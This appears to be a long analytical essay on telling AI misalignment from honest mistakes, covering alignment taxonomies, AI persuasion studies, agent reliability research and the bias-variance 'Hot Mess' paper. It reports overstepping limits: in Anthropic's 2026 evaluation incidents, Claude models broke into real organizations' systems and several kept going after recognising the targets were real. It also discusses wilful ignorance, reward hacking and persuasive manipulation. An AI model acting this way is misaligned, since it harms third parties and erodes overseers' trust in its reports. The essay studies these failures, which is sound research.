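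Negligence is harder to classify. Suppose the evidence justifies only 80% confidence, but the system is 95% confident. It doesn't ask, because it expects to lose only 0.5 by guessing. If it is simply bad at judging its own confidence, this is an error of competence. But perhaps it could have corrected its confidence by reading H's old shopping lists, and didn't bother. Whether to read the lists is the same kind of decision as whether to ask, so we can analyse it the same way. The system may have misjudged how useful the lists would be, or it may have given too little weight to H's loss.

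This can't go on for ever, because at some point the system was merely following a habit. Following a habit doesn't involve comparing drawbacks, so an observer has no comparison in which to look for the missing weight, but can still see whether the habit is selective. If a system checks its work twice when a grader will score it and once when only H will use it, its carelessness towards H looks like a fault of motive. If it is equally careless everywhere, it probably lacks skill.

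With wilful ignorance, the important choice comes before the harmful act. For example, H's shopping list is on the kitchen table, and if oranges are on it, A will have to walk to a shop further away. A doesn't look at the list, walks to the nearer shop and buys apples, sincerely thinking that H probably wants them. At the shop, A seems to be doing its best for H, given what it knows.

But a system that cared only about what H wants would have read the list. Reading it has no downside and reduces the expected loss from 2 to 0. Having more information cannot make the expected result worse for someone who can ignore it, so if A noticed the list, knew what it was and deliberately left it unread, something other than H's wishes affected the decision, in this case the longer walk. If A never noticed the list, it made an honest mistake.

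Ignorance is hardest to classify when training produces it without the system ever choosing to avoid the truth. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that trades on the stock market. Its training rewards it for making money and penalizes it only when it is caught trading on inside information. This might select for a system that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Its ignorance would still not be an accident, because the training rewarded it.

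### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI draw the line

Shah and colleagues classify the trading system as misaligned. In their scheme, a system is misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". A harmful output is a mistake if the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" of a kind the developer did not intend.

The classification depends heavily on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system knows the reason for its output if it could in principle predict that reason, so that the reason is present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it. Shah and colleagues call such reasons intrinsic, and they call reasons that lie in the outside world extrinsic.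 For example, if an assistant jokes about death when nobody has mentioned that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake.

Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes in this way to group harms that call for similar remedies. An intrinsic reason is one that an overseer could find by examining the system. If overseers had all the system's information and used it to judge the outputs correctly, they could rule out misalignment. They still couldn't prevent the joke at the funeral, because the system lacked the relevant fact. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues instead recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system in stages and checking its actions before they take effect. They also say that their groups overlap and don't cover everything.

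This broad sense of knowledge deals well with wilful ignorance, because it takes into account what produced the sincere belief. It also covers the negligent system that has good evidence and doesn't use it. But "misalignment" then includes faults that few people would call motives. One of their examples is a loan-assessment system that is biased against a minority. The system may be far too simple to be trying to do anything, but they count it as misaligned because the bias is inside it.

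OpenAI's Model Spec divides the risks differently:

- Under misaligned goals, the assistant "might pursue the wrong objective".
- Under execution errors, it "may understand the task but make mistakes in execution".
- Under harmful instructions, it might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions".

OpenAI says misaligned goals can come from misalignment, misunderstanding the task, or being misled by a third party. Its February 2025 edition gave only the last two causes, both of which Christiano would normally count as honest mistakes. The April 2025 edition added misalignment. OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to these categories.

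The table applies Christiano's definition and both companies' divisions to the same six cases. OpenAI gives the first three and the last as examples, and Shah and colleagues give the trading system. The remaining entries come from applying each definition to the case.

| Case | Christiano | Shah and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant deletes all the files to "clean up" a desktop | Honest mistake | Mistake, unless the system could have predicted the objection | Misaligned goal |
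| It obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page | Honest mistake, if it took them for the user's wishes | Mistake, on the same condition | Misaligned goal |
| It gives the wrong dose of a medicine | Honest mistake | Mistake, unless the system contained the right figure | Execution error |
| It guesses because it gives the user's loss too little weight | Fault of motive | Misalignment | Misaligned goal |
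| A trading system has learned in training to believe that its fraud is legitimate | Honest mistake, if the belief is sincere | Misalignment | Misaligned goal |
| A user asks for help with a violent act and gets it | Aligned with the user | Misuse | Harmful instruction |

Christiano and OpenAI disagree most sharply about the desktop example. Christiano reads "what the user wants" *de dicto*, so the assistant meets his standard because it aimed to do whatever the user wanted. OpenAI reads the phrase *de re*, as the particular thing the user wanted. The user wanted a tidy desktop and the assistant pursued an empty one, so OpenAI says that it had the wrong objective.

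OpenAI's grouping makes sense as advice to a model. Whether the assistant has misread the request or an attacker has misled it, it can protect the user by checking its assumptions and asking before it does anything with serious consequences. The grouping is less useful for diagnosing failures. If a company reported that half of its model's failures were due to misaligned goals in this sense, readers could not tell whether the model had misread some requests or was working against its users.

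The conditions in the third column show a difficulty with the DeepMind scheme. A large language model has surely learned that people who want a tidy desktop don't want to lose their files. If an error counts as misalignment whenever the relevant knowledge is somewhere in the network, then nearly every careless error by a well-informed model is misalignment. Shah and colleagues don't seem to want this, since they count it as a mistake that an AI system took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. That fits their definition only if nothing inside the system distinguished the sarcasm from real advice, and someone would have to examine the system to find out.

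In the last case, the assistant tried to do what its operator wanted and succeeded, but this harmed someone else. Neither its motive nor its competence failed, at least from the user's point of view. Both companies need a separate category for this because intent alignment protects only the person whose wishes the system serves.

### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind about its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them.

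In each test, Anthropic asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. According to Anthropic, the models therefore thought the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

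So far this is an honest mistake by Christiano's test, and the operator caused it. It is also a mistake in the DeepMind scheme, since the crucial fact was outside the system. It would count as a misaligned goal under OpenAI's division, because the models misunderstood what their task covered. The Model Spec tells OpenAI's own models to treat side effects as real, even when the models are probably in a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. A model following this rule might still have gone ahead, because Anthropic's prompt could count as such an instruction.

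The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The most recent, an internal research model, at first assumed that everything it reached was simulated. When it later found evidence that its target had no connection with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped. Anthropic says the model still went further than the company would want, but otherwise this looks like a well-meaning system correcting a false belief.

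Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was involved in four of the runs. It eventually recognized that the system was real in all four, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it was wrong about what Anthropic had authorized, which would be another honest mistake. Anthropic says that every model that carried on after recognizing a real system made this assumption, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two look more like recklessness, unless there is evidence that the model thought it had permission.

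Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. Early in its run, it reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a 2026 date, which was correct. It never reconsidered, and it interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the simulation.

One explanation is incompetence. A model that has learned mostly from older text may find the current date implausible and reason badly as a result. The other explanation is close to wilful ignorance. The model had a task to finish, only one of the two conclusions allowed it to continue, and it accepted weak evidence for that one. Anthropic's account of the model's reasoning fits both explanations. Under the DeepMind scheme, the classification would depend on whether the network still contained the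 information that the internet was real after the model had reasoned its way to rejecting that view.

Under the rule for asking, Mythos 5 should probably have been more cautious on either explanation. Suppose going ahead would cause a loss of 100 if the organization was real, and stopping to check would cause a loss of 1. A model 95% sure it was in a simulation would expect a loss of 5 from going ahead, so it should stop. It would need to be more than 99% sure to continue. But tests of hacking ability commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic notes, and a model that stopped at every one of them would spoil the test. The loss from stopping might therefore be well above 1, but Mythos 5 had already recognized how serious its action would be if the organization was real.

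Anthropic says that none of the models deliberately tried to escape their test environment, and that they reached the internet by a route that was already open. Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out", which suggests that they meant to escape. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it added that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic was judging its own product, and at the time it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

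Anthropic could decide what to change without settling the classification. It said it would monitor its tests more closely and do more to check outside suppliers' work. It also said that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and that the company would do more training to correct this.

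## Moral errors and changes in the operator's values

Anthropic knew it did not want the break-ins, so it could correct its models without settling what kind of mistake they had made. Moral mistakes can be harder to correct, because the operator may share the mistake or come to approve of the result. Christiano's definition allows an aligned system to make moral and psychological errors, so making these errors rarer is mostly a matter of competence.

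Wei Dai objected that this division puts problems he thought crucial and urgent under competence, which sounds less important than motive. His two examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. He agreed that separating motive from competence could be useful, but disagreed that all the urgent problems concern motive.

### How a helpful system could corrupt values

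Dai's argument starts from a known weakness of machine learning. A trained system usually does well on inputs like those it learned from, but can fail badly when there is a distribution shift, a difference between those inputs and the ones it meets in use. It can also fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has found by searching for mistakes. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People form their values in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random. He thought that even a well-meaning system could lead people there:

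- It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up.
- It could offer options that part of human motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of video game and social media addiction.
- While looking for ways to improve the world, it could in effect search for adversarial examples to people's values.
- It could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, at the user's request or in a sincere attempt to help.

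All of these could lead to value corruption, in which outside influence changes people's values in a way they would reject if they understood it. Dai accepted that new technology would cause some value corruption even without AI, but he expected AI to make it much worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

A can end up searching for adversarial examples without any bad intent. Suppose A considers 1,000 plans for H, of which two are excellent. H would recognize both, but would also mistake 1% of the others, about ten plans, for excellent ones. If A proposes every plan that H would call excellent, about ten of the twelve will be mistakes, even though H judges 99% of plans correctly.

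One reader asked how values could be mistaken when they are the standard by which people call other things mistaken. Dai answered that it doesn't seem right to treat someone's random reaction to an alien situation as their real values. Another reader argued that either people can never recognize the situations in which their values fail, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and an AI system that models them accurately can too. But a person may fall for an argument on first hearing and see through it only after a week of thought. To protect that person, the system has to predict the later judgement, which takes competence as well as good motives.

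Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, which he thought easier to learn than defence. A manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired values, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. People who think their values are simple and complete can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change those values, but anyone who thinks they still have moral questions to work out would also lose messages they might learn from.

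### Evidence from persuasion experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how well AI systems change minds, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The participants did not know whether their partner was human.

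| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as short as the debaters' and send them about as slowly. Its usual replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. The restriction also reduced the number of checkable claims in its conversations from about 37 to about 12.

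The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This matters for Dai's worry about sincere but wrong arguments. Rohin Shah said that a well-motivated system should bring up only arguments it believes are true or likely to be true. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, that restriction protects people only as far as the system's beliefs are correct.

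The experiments are much weaker evidence about values. People may support a policy more because they learn it is cheaper than they thought, without any change in what they care about. Nobody tested whether the participants would have rejected the change if they had understood how it came about. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results don't show how often a system only trying to help would change someone's mind by accident.

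Most of the effect faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to fundamentally change anyone's outlook. Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether repeated conversations, which are closer to how people use chatbots, would sustain or compound the effect.

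The study does support Dai's point that manipulators can easily measure their success. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a persuasion model.

### Waiting until people know what they want

Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated system to see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai agreed that the system would see this, "but actually helping seems much harder". He also asked how the system could tell which actions were high-impact or irreversible before it knew what people valued. Any action uses up time that nobody can get back, so calling an action reversible means that people can undo the effects that matter, and which effects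 matter depends on their values.

Suppose A avoids every action that would be drastic according to any theory of H's values that A takes seriously. This rules out few actions if A is nearly sure what H values, but it may rule out almost everything if A has little idea. Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering. Such a person perhaps ought to spend everything they have on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonization, in which case doing anything else, including waiting, would be an irreversible loss.

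Shah replied that he meant something closer to continuing the status quo. He thought a system should get approval before doing anything people would find crazy. Alex Turner, a researcher working on ways to measure impact, added that a system can be cautious without knowing anyone's true values. It could avoid actions that greatly change its ability to achieve a range of goals, even randomly chosen ones. Turner said that this had worked in experiments he had not yet published, and he expected the remaining losses to be mostly negligible.

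These proposals give the system a workable rule, but they don't remove Dai's difficulty. A rule that favours the status quo rests on a judgement about what matters, which the negative utilitarian would reject. That judgement seems reasonable for a system that shares most people's ordinary concerns, but riskier if the status quo is already doing serious harm.

Asking for approval may also be unsafe. Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI system, full of security holes, that has passed tests on only a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system couldn't safely ask such a person directly about an action it was considering. It would have to break the question into smaller ones that the person could handle, and if it did this badly, it might corrupt the person or draw the wrong conclusion from the answers. Shah suggested expanding what the system does gradually, so that people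 have time to deliberate, but granted that competition from less cautious systems would make this harder.

Shah was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, because a defender probably has to be very competent and can't take its time. He first called this a more distant problem, but later said he didn't like that reason.

### Technical and social remedies

Shah thought that most of these problems needed work on people and institutions. He argued that a well-motivated system could already supply any technical remedy that the operator would want on reflection. If the operator would not want the remedy even then, designers have no obvious way to decide what the system should do instead, and the operator has no reason to use the system.

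Dai's main proposal was to build AI systems that are at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones. A user could then ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a moving argument was sound. Shah's reasoning is compatible with this proposal. An operator might well want such advice, but someone still has to develop the system's ability to give good advice, because willingness alone doesn't provide it.

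Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to solve these problems. Dai asked why this optimism didn't also make research on AI motives less urgent, since people might coordinate to delay AI until that research was finished. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, whereas society had not yet settled how to use advanced AI, and people find it easier to accept limits on something they don't have yet. Dai wondered whether this argument would have seemed just as good when AI development was new. His doubt was reasonable, because anyone who accepted the argument then would have expected people to restrain AI development, and they didn't.

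### Estimating the two risks

Christiano agreed that value corruption was a real problem and put his reasons for ranking it lower into numbers. He saw a better than one in three chance of AI becoming clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", roughly years measured by how much happens in them. In that case he expected failures of alignment to destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future. The expected loss is then

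1/3 × 20% ≈ 6.7%

or about 0.3% a year over the 20 years. He guessed that work on how values change was about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai at first took this to mean that value corruption threatened only 2% of the future's value. Christiano explained that he was comparing the returns on work, not the total at stake.

Dai thought the two risks were comparable, and that each was above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within the 20 years. By Christiano's arithmetic, the loss from value corruption would then also be at least 0.3% a year. Neither had a detailed model behind his numbers, and Dai said he was not sure how to argue the point.

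Christiano sketched the argument that he thought Dai needed. Human values may be very sensitive to their surroundings, so that the changes of a single generation could halve the value of the future. There is perhaps a 50% chance that AI speeds up such changes far more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent them. If better understanding would help, and researchers could realistically reach it in time, the problem matters a lot. Taking all the other steps as certain, the expected loss would be 25%, which fits Dai's estimate. But every step has to hold, and Christiano had two doubts about the value of research:

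- People who care about protecting their values may already know roughly how to do it, once alignment is solved. In the extreme case, someone could reflect in isolation, at their own pace, and take control of their resources when they were ready.
- Most people don't care much how their values change, so lack of understanding may not be the main obstacle.

Dai drew the opposite conclusion from the second point. If users care only a little, protection has to be cheap and easy, which makes research more valuable. He also thought it easier to persuade a few AI designers to build in protection than to persuade all their users to demand it.

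They came closer to agreeing on how many people should work on each problem. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers on AI motives and, as far as he knew, none on value corruption. He suggested that a risk ten times smaller should have about a tenth as many researchers, so at least two. This follows if the value of adding a researcher is the size of the risk divided by the number of people working on it, including that researcher. With risks of 10 and 1, the twentieth researcher on motives is worth 0.5, and the first on value corruption is worth 1. Christiano accepted a ratio of about ten to one.

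### Whether an operator can be wrong about values

Christiano preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how they evolve. Dai thought this assumed moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people think or want. Mathematicians want true beliefs, not just beliefs that change in ways they prefer. If there are moral truths, people may also be wrong about how their values ought to develop. Dai feared that Christiano's wording made the problem sound easier than it might be, and made failure sound less serious, since whatever values people ended up with would still be theirs.

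Suppose H wants to discover their true values by spending a year only with people who agree with them, and asks A to arrange it. Dai argued that under anti-realism A could only check whether H really wants this. Under realism, A could also judge whether the plan was likely to lead to the truth, and warn H or refuse to help if not.

Christiano replied that this was too narrow a reading of "want". He meant an idealized want, so if H would regret the year on reflection, A would have a reason to warn H under either view. He could not think of an AI system that would be adequate under one view but not the other. He thought realism might even make the problem easier, because people could correct their errors against a fixed truth.

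This answers Dai's example, but the two views can still differ if H learns all the relevant facts, thinks for as long as they like, and endorses something wrong anyway. A realist would say that a system serving H's idealized wants then does wrong, while most anti-realists would say that H has made no mistake.

One reason to take this possibility seriously is that natural selection may have shaped some human values in a way that gives us grounds to distrust them. Dale and Saad discuss arguments for this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. For example, if people favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors to reproduce, that is no evidence that their group matters more. Someone who reflects with the same bias may just become better at defending it. Dale and Saad argue that alignment research has to deal with such arguments on a wide range of views about the nature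 of morality, so rejecting moral realism would not be enough to avoid them.

### The operator who wants something harmful

An operator can also want something harmful without being mistaken about anything.

**Example – the sister's savings**

H asks A to write messages that will persuade H's sister to hand over her savings.

Perhaps H wrongly believes that the sister has plenty of money. As with the grapefruit, an aligned A should tell H what it knows rather than simply obey.

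Perhaps H knows that she will be left with nothing, but would be ashamed of the request after a night's sleep. On Christiano's idealized reading, A should again hold back. To decide this, A has to predict what H would think on reflection, and if it predicts badly, it may override a wish that H would have stood by.

Or perhaps H knows everything, has thought it over, and still wants the money. In that case, an A that is trying to do what H wants will write the messages.

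Idealizing H's wishes removes errors and passing impulses, but it may not remove greed or cruelty. If these remain, a more competent A does more harm, because it writes better messages. Dai made the same point about an AI system aligned with one person, who could use it to manipulate someone else. Shah wanted to deal with this in ways other than technical research, such as convincing everyone to be cautious, because he saw little hope of building a system that corrects for something its operator doesn't want corrected.

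A moral realist might hope that H, after enough reflection, would discover that the plan was wrong and give it up. But even if there is a moral truth, H may never find it or care about it. Better knowledge of H's wishes therefore won't protect the sister, who needs either some limit on what A will do for H or a law that restrains H.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano had already withdrawn the wording that used his definition to rank research problems. In reply to Dai, he went further and said it was not obvious that alignment deserved higher priority than the problems Dai had raised. He also admitted that defining "alignment" was loaded because people already used the word. But he denied having moved anything out of the scope of alignment, saying that earlier definitions were already a mess and only some included defending values against manipulation.

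He still thought motivation was the most urgent part, but promised to be more careful in how he said so. Shah said he had not been thinking of Dai's problems when he called motivation the urgent part, because he classed them as strategy. Shah would have liked to keep the division without any claim about urgency, but suspected it was too late to separate the two.

Dai suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad problem and using "motivation" for the narrow one. Christiano preferred "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and "alignment" for the narrow one. Dai thought Christiano's names were the best on their merits and said he would be happy to use them if everyone could agree to switch.

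## Whether ordinary progress will supply the competence

Shah hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later. This is easier to accept if competence will arrive anyway, because companies want to sell better products. The argument runs:

1. Developers lose money when their systems make errors, so they pay to remove them.
2. More capable systems make fewer errors.
3. The errors that remain are small, and people can see and correct them.
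4. Competence will therefore arrive without special effort, and safety researchers can concentrate on motives.

The first three steps of the argument are true of many errors, but the conclusion follows only if they are also true of the errors that could do the most harm, which may be rare or hard to notice.

### What developers pay to fix

Customers care about errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. A company whose assistant keeps booking the wrong flights will lose business to a rival. But its incentive to fix an error depends on whether it finds the error and who suffers from it.

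**Example – two faults**

A developer's system has two faults. One wastes 1 unit of a customer's time in one task out of a hundred. The other does 10,000 units of damage in one task out of a million. Both cause the same average loss of 0.01 units per task.

In tests on 1,000 tasks, the developer should see the time-wasting fault about ten times but has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the destructive one. Even if it finds the destructive fault, the developer has less reason to fix it if most of the damage falls on people who are not its customers.

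Disasters attract publicity, lawsuits and new laws, which gives a sensible developer an incentive to prevent them even when outsiders would bear most of the harm. But this incentive works best after a disaster has happened, and only if people can trace the harm to the system and the developer survives to learn from it.

Developers can also sell unreliable systems. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers check the output before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they think it could be unacceptable working alone. Customers who check everything at first may later check less, by which time the developer has already made the sale.

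### Reliability across repeated attempts

Newer systems clearly complete a larger share of the tasks they are given, which is the usual measure of progress. Rabanser and colleagues also measured other properties, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had verified as free of errors.

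The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose, and they asked the agents how confident they were in their results. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

The details are more mixed:

- Models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some still failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.
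- Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse.
- The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often. Serious violations were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.
- Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time.

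For this last finding, Rabanser and colleagues gave each task a consistency score of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of attempts. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other completes every task four times out of five, so it scores only 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

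However, an agent that never completes a task is perfectly consistent and scores 1, while a better agent that completes it nine times out of ten scores 0.64. Some of the apparent lag in reliability may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks that earlier ones always failed. The overall score also leaves out rule-breaking, the area where models improved most, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare, severe failures. They acknowledge that the measures could be combined in other ways and that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do.

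The study therefore shows that some kinds of reliability improve faster than others, not that better models are no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that confidence estimates and rule-following improved because developers deliberately trained for them. If so, this supports the premise that developers fix errors, but it counts against the idea that reliability improves automatically with general ability.

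### The gap between half the time and nearly always

Task length gives another way to look at reliability. METR estimates how long a task a system can complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It also estimates the shorter length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time. A simple model shows why these lengths differ. If a system is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

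P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. For a system with an h of ten hours, this gives:

| Reliability required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

These figures come from the formula, not from METR's tests. Real systems don't fail at a steady rate, because they can notice a mistake and recover, and can get stuck on a particular kind of task, however short.

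The formula partly supports the argument from ordinary progress. Whenever h doubles, every length in the table doubles, so reliability does improve. But to complete ten-hour tasks 99% of the time, this system would need an h about 69 times longer, or slightly more than six further doublings. Companies may start giving it ten-hour tasks well before then.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of capable models will look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like a muddle. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their method divides a system's error on a task into two parts:

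Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another when it tries the same task again. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The measure is the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. A result of 0 means the system makes the same error every time, and a result of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

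**Example – ten oranges**

H wants ten oranges and sends a system to the shop four times. The table shows three ways it might go wrong.

| Oranges bought | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 6, 10, 6, 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The first two rows have the same total error of 9, but in the first row it is all bias and in the second it is all variance.

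A better system can have higher error-incoherence. If an improvement reduced the third row's bias² from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, the total error would fall from 8 to 3, but error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 67%.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gives to each option:

Error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

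Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's set of probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over all attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over attempts. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Two other versions of the calculation gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included scientific questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

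Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every task and frontier model they measured. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were less consistent in the longer attempts. When they instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

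Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and accuracy rose fastest with model size on the hardest questions. The larger models' remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence on the hardest ones stayed about the same or rose with size, in a noisy trend.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. In a separate survey, people judged more intelligent humans, animals, machines and organizations to be less coherent, but the survey collected opinions and didn't measure errors.

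Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If H asked the system in the third row four separate times how many oranges to buy, and then bought the average, the variance would fall from 4 to 1. Averaging doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo. Four agents can each suggest how to repair a database, but if one of them deletes it, the other agents' suggestions can't reverse the deletion.

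Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure in ways that defeat the measure's purpose. They also warn that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors disappear.

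### Why bias is not bad intent

The distinction between bias and variance does not match the one between motive and competence, because a lack of competence can also cause bias. On the shopping trips, the system that always buys seven oranges may be trying to buy the right number but have a basket that holds only seven. Its error would then be all bias, with no fault of motive.

The system that buys seven or thirteen may want to make money at H's expense, buying seven when it can keep the change and thirteen when it can sell the extra fruit. Its error is then all variance, even though its motive is steady. Variance can also come from an unstable motive, if the system cares about H on some trips and not on others.

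In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, RobertM argues that the smallest of the models that imitated a program had high bias because they couldn't follow the program, not because they had a different goal. He concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about what a very capable system with bad motives would do.

RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used on its own. By their definition, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent", although it would hardly ever go wrong. A rock would be perfectly coherent, because it always does the same thing. RobertM adds that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, so the abstract gives too much weight to the exceptions. For example, when the researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 models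 on one set of questions, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five difficulty groups.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect muddled behaviour: only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems steadily optimize anything. RobertM quotes a reply in which Claude Opus 4.5 notes that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers train systems to complete long and difficult tasks rather than choosing them at random, and such tasks require a system to keep working towards a goal.

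One of the researchers accepted some of the criticism in a reply under the post. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent in the current version of their blog post.

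*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two answers to a question, while a longer chain could support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers with any model, because of the questions. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors have several causes. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation but weigh the considerations wrongly. Only the last is a fault of motive. The post proposes repeating failed tasks, either placing the missing information just before the decision or letting the agent ask for more, to see which failures disappear. Its author expects most failures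 to come from losing track, but reports no results.

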